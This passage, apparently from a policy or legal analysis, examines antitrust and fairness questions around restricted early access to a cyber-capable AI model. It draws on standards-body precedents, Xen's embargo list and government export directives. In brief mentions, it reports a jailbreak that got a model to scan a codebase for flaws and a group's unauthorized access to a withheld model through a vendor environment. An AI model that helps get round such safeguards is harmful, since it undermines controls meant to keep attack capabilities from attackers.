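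In 2004 Congress added a legal incentive for standards bodies that have the features listed in Circular A-119. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, courts judge a qualifying body's standards work by the rule of reason. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of this work, it is liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages.

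The law partly answers Powell's worry about nonprofits by letting a body like ASME limit the damages it owes, but it does not protect the companies that take part. A manufacturer that manipulated the body's decision would still face triple damages.

### Licensing patents to everyone

A standard that includes patented technology needs more than fair voting. Once manufacturers have built their products around the standard, the patent owner can demand far more from them than the technology was worth when they could still have chosen an alternative. Standards bodies therefore commonly ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

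A company that wants a licence can often enforce a patent holder's promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms as a contract. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products that used its video patents, and another 2.25% for its Wi-Fi patents. Each demand came to $4.50 on a $200 Xbox. In 2013 a federal judge in Seattle set the FRAND rates at about half a cent per Xbox for the video patents and 3.5 cents for the Wi-Fi patents. The Supreme Court had warned in *Trinko* that judges are badly placed to set prices, but the Seattle judge did so because Motorola had promised reasonable terms without saying what they were.

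When many companies own patents in one standard, they can combine them in a patent pool and sell a single licence. This saves manufacturers from negotiating with each owner, but it could also let competitors fix prices. In June 1997 the Justice Department cleared a pool for MPEG-2, the video compression standard used for DVDs and digital television.

The clearance relied on several features of the plan. An independent expert would check that each patent was essential to the standard, because pooling alternative patents would end the normal price competition between their owners. The pool would offer the same licence to everyone, and owners could still license their patents separately. Manufacturers could develop competing technologies. In return for the pool's licence, they had to license their own essential patents, but only on fair and reasonable terms.

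Companies can still dispute the terms of such a licence, as a recent case over HDMI, the standard for connecting screens to other devices, shows. Wong-Ervin and colleagues report that manufacturers pay $10,000 a year plus 15 cents per device. When the HDMI licensing company sued Availink for unpaid fees, Availink countered that the licence bundled in patents Availink did not need, without identifying them. It also complained that the 15-cent fee had not fallen since 2002, although some of the patents had expired.

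On 31 December 2025 a federal court in California rejected Availink's antitrust claims. Inflation had reduced the real cost of the fee, manufacturers had shipped nearly 14 billion HDMI devices, and licensees could use competing connectors. The court treated the complaint about unneeded patents as a dispute over price.

Equal terms can still burden a small company more than a large one. At the HDMI rates, a manufacturer that sells a million devices a year pays 16 cents for each, while one that sells 10,000 pays $1.15.

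### Xen's early-warning list

Early notice of software flaws is a closer technical precedent for Project Glasswing. Xen is free software that lets one server run many separate virtual machines, which hosting companies rent to different customers. A serious flaw in Xen can let one customer take over the server and everyone else's machines on it. When Xen's security team learns of a flaw, it prepares a patch and sends it first to the organisations on its pre-disclosure list. These organisations keep the details secret until an agreed date, and this period of secrecy is called an embargo.

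In 2012 a hosting provider had to be large to join Xen's closed security list, and a software vendor or distributor needed a widely used product. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012) gives the security team's account of a dispute that year. In April the team sent members of the list a patch for a serious flaw and planned to publish it on 1 May. One member demanded more time. When the team refused, the member lobbied other members and exaggerated how many of them agreed. It also pressured the employers of some people on the team, without success. Finally it pressured the employer of the person who had found the flaw, and this worked because Xen's rules let the discoverer set the date. The team published the patch on 12 June, six weeks late.

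Some members had fixes ready by the original date but had to hold them back. Word of the problem leaked anyway. The team had also turned away a cloud provider that seemed too small to qualify.

On Xen's mailing list, Thomas Goirand asked whether small hosts "can be hacked and die, while the big ones are safe". Alan Cox, a Linux developer, replied that Linux had considered a similar list for service providers and decided against it. He said that a fair admission rule was almost impossible to write and that every extra member would mean more leaks. He also expected excluded companies to stop reporting flaws to a list that told their rivals first.

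Later in the same discussion, another developer proposed ending early notice altogether and telling everyone as soon as a patch was ready. During an embargo, a company that distributes software can only prepare an update, but a hosting company may be able to install it and protect its customers before its competitors know about the flaw. Telling everyone at once is the fairest solution, but attackers would see the patch before some companies had installed it. He thought attackers would gain little from that, but AI models that write exploits have since increased the risk.

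Xen kept its list but opened it to smaller firms. After polling its community, the project proposed admitting hosting providers and software vendors of any size (Xen Project, *Security disclosure process discussion update*), and the change took effect in May 2013. In 2015 the project moved applications to a public mailing list so that anyone could check or add to them (Xen Project, 2015).

Xen Project's *Security policy* now lists the evidence an applicant must provide, such as a public price list and a contact for reporting flaws. The security team posts its decision publicly, and a rejected applicant can appeal through the project's governance process. Members may usually install a patch before the embargo ends, and each advisory specifies whether they can.

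Opening the rules brought in few members at first. The policy's change history records only one new member between May 2013 and late September 2014. Then 27 organisations joined in six days, while Amazon and Rackspace were rebooting servers to fix a Xen flaw that was still secret. Many smaller hosts had probably not realised what membership offered. The list now has about 75 members, from Amazon and Alibaba to OnePoundWebHosting. In December 2015 both IBM and the much smaller Linode scheduled updates before Xen made several flaws public, as Fortune (2015) reported.

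Organisations that use Xen but do not sell services or software based on it still need roughly 300,000 virtual machines to qualify, so a hospital that runs Xen on its own servers has to wait for the public announcement. Xen has also dealt with the lobbying problem by giving its security team control over any change to the announcement date once members know about a flaw. The project last changed its rules on embargo control in January 2026, more than 13 years after the dispute.

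### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors from Intel and other makers. They could let a malicious program read another program's data, which in a cloud might belong to a different customer. Researchers told the chipmakers about the flaws in mid-2017, and the companies involved planned to publish the details on 9 January 2018. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2018-001* (2018) noted that much of the information came out early.

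Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws for months when smaller cloud companies learned about them from the news, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Six of the smaller companies, including DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH, quickly began working on a response together. Exoscale, which joined them later, complained in *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* that Intel had "left just about everybody in the dark". At that point, only one of Exoscale's sites was protected against all the published flaws.

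Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, Amazon and five other companies that January. They accepted that early disclosure could help attackers, but asked why the companies had imposed the embargo and whether they had considered its effect on those left out. At a hearing in July, senators criticised Intel for reportedly telling Chinese companies about the flaws before it told the US government.

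The smaller cloud companies that learned of Spectre and Meltdown from the news were worse off than the host that Xen had turned away in 2012. That host could read and challenge Xen's published policy, while the smaller companies had not known there was a group to join.

### How far do these cases fit a withheld model?

Like an early-warning list, Project Glasswing let its members repair their systems while competitors remained exposed. Anthropic announced the program publicly, so excluded firms knew about it, but the company published no admission test and named only eleven of its roughly 50 original partners. Xen shows that a group can publish its criteria, decisions and members' names while keeping the security flaws secret.

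However, a Xen member normally learns of a particular flaw about two working weeks early. A Glasswing partner got a tool that could find new flaws in almost any software, about six months before most outsiders could apply for it. Partners therefore gained more from being admitted, but admitting the wrong organisation was also more dangerous, because a dishonest user of Mythos could search for flaws wherever it liked, not just exploit or leak those on a list. Xen accepts a price list and a contact address as sufficient evidence, but a lab has good reason to ask for more.

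*Hydrolevel* is most relevant when a lab relies on someone else's judgement. Anthropic accepts accreditation from CREST or full membership of FIRST as proof that a testing firm is genuine. Both are security industry membership organisations, and FIRST asks new teams to find existing members to sponsor them. If a competitor used its position in such a body to block a young testing firm unfairly, the firm might have a claim against the competitor and the body, even though Anthropic had done nothing wrong. The firm's loss would be limited, because Anthropic also accepts other proof, such as credit for finding a flaw. A lab would face the risk more directly if it let its partners' employees help review applications.

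The comparison between AI labs and standards consortia is weaker on the duty to share. An HDMI socket is useful because so many other devices have one, so the standard's owners want nearly every manufacturer to buy a licence. A lab withholds a model because it thinks wide use would be dangerous, and each new user adds risk as well as revenue. The MPEG-2 pool could safely offer its licence to everyone, while a lab could at most admit everyone who passes the same checks.

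A patent owner also gets something in return for a FRAND promise, because manufacturers build its technology into their products. Labs have made no such bargain. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in an April announcement, but a rejected applicant would probably struggle to enforce that promise as a contract.

The standards cases also involved competitors acting together, as did the cases about the Associated Press and the St. Louis railroads. A withheld model belongs to a single lab. If that lab, acting alone, rejects a security vendor, the vendor cannot rely on *Radiant Burners*, however arbitrary the decision. That could change if other companies agreed to treat the lab's approval as a seal. For example, if the big cloud providers agreed to let only vendors with Mythos access scan systems on their servers, a vendor without access would be in the same position as a burner maker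 whose customers could not get gas, and it could sue the cloud providers over their agreement.

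## Does the security reason justify leaving others out?

The security reason justifies a short closed phase for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but it only partly explains why most outsiders had to wait six months to apply. Early access gave defenders time to repair software, though people fixed flaws far more slowly than the model found them. Under US law, a lab that chooses its partners on its own hardly needs the security reason. If the partners agreed among themselves to keep out their rivals, security would probably fail as a defence.

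### The head-start argument

At its strongest, Anthropic's case for starting with a small group has five premises:

1. A model like Mythos Preview makes it much cheaper to find serious flaws and write exploits for them.
2. Attackers will get similar models before long, whatever Anthropic does.
3. Defenders who get the model earlier can fix many of the flaws first.
4. Every extra user makes it more likely that an attacker gets in early too.
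5. A few organisations maintain the software that most people depend on, so a small group can make most of the important repairs.

If all five are true, a lab should begin with the maintainers of the most widely used software and admit others as repairs progress and safeguards improve.

Mozilla's results and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks are good evidence that the model was as capable as Anthropic said. It is harder to say when attackers will catch up. OpenAI had a similar model within weeks, but that model had safeguards. Attackers would gain most from an equally strong open-weight model, because no lab can supervise its use. Open-weight models still trailed by several months.

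OpenAI accepted much of this argument but drew a different conclusion. Its action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) predicted that advanced cyber capabilities would almost certainly spread around the world. But it argued that limiting them to a very small group of partners was a mistake, because "attackers will not wait" and weaker models already help criminals. OpenAI wanted to equip trusted defenders at every level, including local governments. It had a commercial interest in this position because it was selling a more open program than Anthropic's.

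OpenAI also conceded in the plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run a frontier model themselves, and it intended to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. This supports starting with organisations that protect many others, but it also makes the choice of vendors more important, because these smaller institutions would depend on them.

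### How quickly did defenders fix the flaws?

A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. In May, Anthropic gave a total for the flaws its partners had found but not for those they had fixed. It did report that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

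Open-source projects were much slower. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by 2 November, and they had patched 629, or 12%, up from 6% in May. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

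That estimate is rough. The dashboard can miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and many of the reported flaws are minor. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. On the other hand, a patch protects users only after they install it, and the dashboard does not measure how many have.

Much of the delay came before maintainers heard about a flaw. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94% of those were real. Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws to maintainers, mainly because it lacked the people to do so.

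The slow repairs support a cautious release, because an attacker with the model could have found many of the same flaws while they were still open. But they also show that six months was never going to be enough to repair open-source software, and that keeping other companies out did little to speed up the repairs. A company that scans its own code does not have to wait for a volunteer to respond. Anthropic said this was a large part of why Claude Security customers patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. Excluded companies could probably have repaired their own software quickly with Mythos Preview, so leaving them out harmed security as well as competition.

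Defenders elsewhere were also patching more flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 in October alone. That is more than all the patches on Anthropic's dashboard, so most of the Linux patches must have started with reports from someone other than Anthropic, though Glasswing partners may have sent some of those reports. British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

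### Does every extra user add risk?

*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST) that predates the programs of 2026, concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access to a model increases. The finding rests on working groups, interviews and a survey, so it is expert judgement rather than measurement. It also covers the whole range from restricted models to ones anyone can download, whereas admitting one more bank to a service the lab monitors is a much smaller step.

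The chance of a leak grows with the number of partners, even if each one is unlikely to cause it. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider use the model during a six-month period, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 partners, 63% with 200, and over 99% with 1,000. This gives a lab that wants to prevent any leak a good reason to start with few partners. If it wants to serve thousands of defenders, it has to assume that leaks will happen, and needs to detect them quickly and limit the damage.

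Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group had been using Mythos Preview, the Project Glasswing model, without permission since its release. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment.

The incident shows that people will try to get into a restricted model, but it only weakly supports keeping the list of partners short. One member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor to Anthropic, so a smaller Glasswing would probably not have kept the group out. The lab can at least cut off such users once it detects them, but they will still know about any flaws they have already found.

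By autumn, attackers were making progress without Mythos. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks from September. The agency said these attacks cost little, largely because attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

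Resold access is a good reason to check who opens an account and monitor how they use it. No lab's admission rules can restrict who uses open models.

The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. So these attackers did not need the subtle flaws that Mythos is unusually good at finding. Withholding the model may have kept attackers from finding such flaws, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, and the NCSC's findings don't show which.

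The view that attackers gain more than defenders in the short term has better support. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects this because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reach a similar conclusion, partly because attacking costs less than defending. They suggest that the ethical course is to withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it helps defence. Mythos Preview without safeguards probably met that condition in April, though a version that only suggested patches for a customer's own code probably did not.

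### Marketing and scarce computing power

Singh reports that some critics consider the secrecy around Mythos a marketing gimmick, and says that AI firms have a history of "crying wolf", citing OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Axios also pointed out that selective access let both labs make money from their strongest models while they considered selling shares to the public.

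The timing in June looks suspicious at first. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other lab had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it launched Fable 5, which it described as "safe for general use". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

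An innocent explanation is that Anthropic had not fully solved the problem of designing safeguards by 9 June and decided to release a product that was less useful to security professionals. It had said that safeguards needed to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not very precise. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards would also block some legitimate security work.

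The independent tests also count against the marketing theory, because they confirmed that the model was unusually capable. Withholding it may have been good publicity as well as a sensible precaution. The secrecy that Schneier criticised in June is a separate problem. Anthropic has since published many more details on its dashboard, but only for flaws in open-source software.

A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5, which suggests it was expensive to run. A lab that could not serve everyone would have had to limit the number of customers even if the model had been harmless.

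But a lab short of computing power could have raised its price or capped each customer's use. It wouldn't have needed to choose customers by how important their software was, and it would have had little reason to offer $100 million in free credits. A shortage also can't explain much of the restriction after 9 June, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Once Anthropic was selling one to the public, it could presumably have run the other for more customers too. Outsiders can't check how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April, so they can't rule out that a shortage affected the size of the first group.

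A lab's real motive could matter in court. In *Image Technical Services v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), Kodak had refused to sell spare parts to independent repair companies and later defended the refusal by citing its patents. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict against Kodak on the refusal, partly because the manager responsible for parts had testified that patents did not cross his mind at the time. If a lab's staff wrote internally that it was restricting a model because it was short of computing power or wanted to protect its own code scanner, that message could similarly undermine a security defence.

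### The risk to companies left out

Singh worries that excluded companies would be more exposed to attack. To test this, suppose a small company writes payroll software for restaurants. It is not a Glasswing partner and its code is not open source, so nobody with Mythos Preview is looking for flaws in it.

With an enterprise plan, the company could have used Claude Security with a public model from about the start of May, and with Mythos 5 from 21 August. It was worse protected than a partner, but it could still search its code with a better model than most criminals had, because attackers who relied on open models mostly had weaker tools. Its main worry was the rare attacker with stronger tools, such as a government or the group that got into Mythos Preview. A company too small for an enterprise plan had fewer options.

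Earlier attempts to control hacking tools also created problems for defenders. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to the list of controlled items. According to Happe and colleagues, critics thought the controls would hinder routine work, such as reporting flaws across borders. After a backlash from researchers and companies, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the countries later narrowed it.

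### Can companies argue that competition is unsafe?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a safety argument for an agreement among competitors. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society claimed that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, and that people might die in badly designed buildings.

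The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. Even under the rule of reason, a court does not consider whether competition is good, because Congress settled that when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", so an industry that wants such an exception has to ask Congress.

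Suppose the security vendors in Glasswing had agreed to keep out smaller competitors because a market with many Mythos users would be too dangerous. Their argument would be very close to the engineers', and a court would probably reject it. The vendors would have a stronger case for a rule requiring every member, large or small, to use secure logins and report leaks. Such a rule makes it possible to share a dangerous tool at all, and it does not depend on whether an applicant competes with anyone.

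A lab that acts alone has more legal freedom to leave others out, because section 1 does not apply to its decision and it usually has no duty to supply anyone. If a plaintiff accuses it of giving up profit to weaken a rival, the lab can answer that it turned down the money to avoid being blamed for a major cyberattack, and it does not have to prove that society is better off.

Even when a single firm must justify its restrictions, a court may accept security as a benefit to competition. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit accepted Apple's argument that its control over iPhone apps improved security and privacy, because many customers want those features, which distinguish Apple's phones from others. A lab could make the same argument about safeguards that attract banks to its models. The argument is weaker when the lab refuses to sell a model, since the refusal doesn't benefit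 a customer who wanted to buy it.

### Europe's demand for proof

European law lets a dominant company defend its conduct by showing an objective justification, such as a need to protect health or safety. The company has to provide the evidence, and the conduct must not go further than necessary.

*Hilti v. Commission* (1991) shows that courts can be very sceptical of safety as a reason for shutting out competitors. Hilti made nail guns and the cartridges that power them. Customers found it difficult to buy the cartridges without Hilti's nails because of the company's sales practices, which Hilti defended by arguing that other companies' nails were unsafe in its guns. The EU's lower court ruled against Hilti. Britain, where the complaints arose, already had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. The court held that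 a dominant company should not drive out products just because it considers them dangerous or inferior. The Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

A lab has a better case than Hilti because it is withholding its own model over what some customers might do with it, whereas Hilti wanted to get rid of other companies' nails. Laws against hacking punish attackers afterwards, but they do not stop a lab from giving attackers a powerful tool. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab could argue that it was doing what the law expects.

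*Hilti* would do more damage to a dominant lab's defence if the lab refused to supply a vendor because it thought the vendor's product was unsafe. The lab would need evidence about that product and would have to explain why a milder measure would not have worked. A court might also ask why the lab had not reported the problem to a regulator instead.

### Were there less restrictive options?

US courts ask a similar question, but the plaintiff has to propose the alternative and prove it would work. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) that companies do not have to use the least restrictive means. In the Ninth Circuit, the alternative must be virtually as effective as the existing restriction without costing significantly more. Epic failed this test in its lawsuit against Apple.

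By late 2026, both labs had adopted several milder measures themselves.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public model that blocks risky requests | From February | From June for a Mythos-class model |
| Identity checks for applicants | From February | By May for Opus, from October for Mythos |
| Results without direct access to the model | Through approved partner products | From August |
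| Help with repairs for outsiders | Credits from February | Open-source reports and donations from April |

Neither lab is known to have set an end date for exclusive access in advance. In April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, but made no similar promise about admitting outsiders. An end date would have helped excluded vendors plan, and Anthropic could have reserved the right to extend it if the safeguards were not ready.

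OpenAI's program shows that a lab could check applicants' identities in February, but not that such checks would have been enough for Mythos Preview, which was more capable than the model OpenAI was offering at the time. Anthropic also had no experience running safeguards on such a strong model. A court would judge the April decision by what Anthropic knew then, and would probably accept a closed start.

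The later delay is harder to defend. By 22 May, Anthropic was already checking security professionals who wanted fewer restrictions on its weaker models. It did not offer them Mythos until October, even for defensive work under safeguards. Anthropic spent some of that time designing controls for a more dangerous model. But it now aims to approve applicants for the lowest tier in two days, after fairly simple checks, so it could probably have opened a small version of that tier during the summer.

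Scans with Mythos could perhaps have started even sooner, since Anthropic considers them much less risky than direct access. They still carry some risk, because an attacker could use a list of flaws and a lab cannot always tell who owns the code. But checks on business customers would have reduced that risk, and many more companies could have repaired their software before autumn.

Limiting what partners could do with Mythos Preview would have addressed the competition problem more directly. Singh suggests that regulators examine whether partners use the model only to secure their systems or also to improve the products they sell. Under a strict limit, CrowdStrike could have used the model in April to repair its own software but not to win customers from smaller vendors. But its customers, including hospitals, would have had to wait for better protection. Anthropic could have reduced that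 delay by letting vendors use the model for customers in urgent cases, or by admitting several smaller vendors at the same time.

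## What changes when governments help decide who gets access?

When officials help choose a lab's customers, an excluded firm gets some legal rights that it doesn't have against a private company. For example, it can demand records from an agency, and sometimes reasons. But in 2026 the US government influenced access mostly through informal requests and unpublished rules, which are hard to challenge in court. It also issued one binding order, which cut off foreign users no matter how trustworthy they were.

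### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on the day Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order also gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for labs.

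Under that framework, a lab would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The lab would work with the government to select those partners. An earlier version of the plan had a 90-day window, according to the Miami Herald. Ordinary customers could wait much longer than 30 days, because that limit applies only to the release to partners.

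Early access under the order is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing partners. It gives more attention to small organisations than the labs' first programs did. A separate part directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

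The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form", but noted that it creates an extensive system for reviewing models before release. Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power instead.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export".

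Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. A lab normally knows which company holds an account, but not the nationality of every employee who uses it, so Anthropic probably had no quick way to block only foreign nationals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

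According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, in which someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but if its account is accurate, the directive did little to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers.

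Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, reportedly helped alert officials. A partner that finds a flaw in a lab's safeguards has a good reason to report it, and an investor has nothing obvious to gain from a shutdown. Amazon's role is therefore weak evidence that it meant to hurt anyone, but it suggests that a partner can affect every other customer's access by going to the government.

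Some partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview because the directive named only the two newer models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, still had access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access only weeks after reportedly joining the program. Both Cisco and ENISA work on cyber defence, and no public evidence shows that ENISA misused the model.

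The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small approved group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5, which lacked cyber safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, which had them. That order makes sense if the approved users were trustworthy, but it left ordinary customers without the safer product.

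On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls completely. Its letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. Anthropic could then legally supply ENISA again, though the letter did not require it to.

### OpenAI's staged launch

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it started with about 20 companies instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

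Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that group. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had agreed to approve access one customer at a time. Axios had reported that the government approved the companies. If officials had a veto, they were deciding, without a published rule or a formal order, who could buy a commercial product.

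| Restriction | Legal form | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export directive | 12 June | Controls lifted 30 June, service back 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Export directive | 12 June | Eased for an approved group 26 June, lifted 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to OpenAI | 26 June | White House cleared general launch by 8 July |

Each of these restrictions lasted less than three weeks, while most outsiders waited six months to apply for a Mythos model. The restrictions still seriously disrupted companies that had built products on Fable 5, because those companies had no warning.

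### A secret partner list

In July, accounts conflicted over whether the government would control the labs' partner lists. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom expected future releases through programs such as Glasswing and Daybreak to need explicit government approval of each partner. Another account in the report placed this power with the White House through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

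Later events only partly fit the prediction. Both labs widened their programs in August. The rules Anthropic published in October call for joint review with the government only in the highest tier, Specialized Access. Officials may have more influence in private, but under the public rules the lab decides most admissions.

On 4 August the White House presented its voluntary framework to leading AI companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already suggested changes to a draft, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework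 was still unpublished.

Partner status was already valuable by then. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called it possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", though nobody outside the administration understood how the program worked. A small security company therefore could not find out what it had to improve to qualify, while the largest labs had helped edit the rules.

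On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued mainly that the public must be able to oversee a process that could restrict its own access to AI. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies disadvantages smaller and open-source labs and could entrench the largest labs' models. A small lab has to guess when a model will trigger a review, and security vendors and hospitals that want to become partners face a similar problem.

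There is a good argument for keeping the capability test secret, because a foreign lab or a criminal could learn from it which abilities most worry the NSA. Secrecy about how to apply is much harder to defend. Anthropic publicly states what evidence it wants from applicants for its most sensitive tier without revealing how an attack works.

### What the White House accord covers

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies set for these commitments in December.

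By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these commitments covers who gets a withheld model, how companies choose partners or what a rejected applicant can do. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

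### Does official approval protect companies?

In the 1930s, surplus gasoline was pushing down prices in the United States. Large oil companies arranged to buy it from small refiners, which kept it from being dumped on the market and held prices up. When the government prosecuted them, the companies argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) because Congress had set a procedure for getting antitrust immunity, and officials could not replace it with informal approval.

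Suppose a White House adviser suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI both deny a security vendor access, and the two labs agree. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, the adviser's suggestion would not make their agreement lawful. If the six signatories of the September accord used their meetings to agree on which customers to reject, the presence of officials would not make that agreement lawful either.

When Anthropic stopped serving foreign nationals because the Commerce Department ordered it to, it was obeying the law rather than agreeing with a competitor or choosing to weaken a rival. But a binding order protects a lab only for the conduct it covers. The June directive would not have covered a private deal with partners about which American vendors to readmit first.

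OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 falls between these cases. OpenAI could not claim it was compelled to limit access, because a government request is not an order. But it had little need for that defence, since a lab usually breaks no antitrust law by choosing its own customers. The request would also help OpenAI show that it had a believable reason for turning customers away.

Detailed regulation sometimes displaces antitrust law even without a specific order. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of colluding when they sold newly issued shares. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the securities regulator closely supervised those sales, and antitrust courts might punish conduct that the regulator permitted. The voluntary AI framework is far weaker than that supervision. Even regulation by a federal commission did not protect Otter Tail, which lost its antitrust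 case over power lines. Regulation can still make judges more reluctant to create a duty to supply, as it did in *Trinko*.

The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they cooperate through voluntary agreements for national defence and follow the Act's procedures. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work. In 2020 the government used the Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The government could do the same for a group of labs and security vendors, but the June order does not invoke the Act.

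Government involvement also gives companies a safer way to work against a rival. Antitrust law generally protects attempts to persuade the government, even by a company that wants to hurt its competitors. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about railroads lobbying against truckers. Two security vendors that agreed to press Anthropic to reject a smaller rival could face a boycott claim, but they would usually be safe if they asked the NSA to keep the same rival off its list, unless their request was a sham.

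### Challenging a government decision

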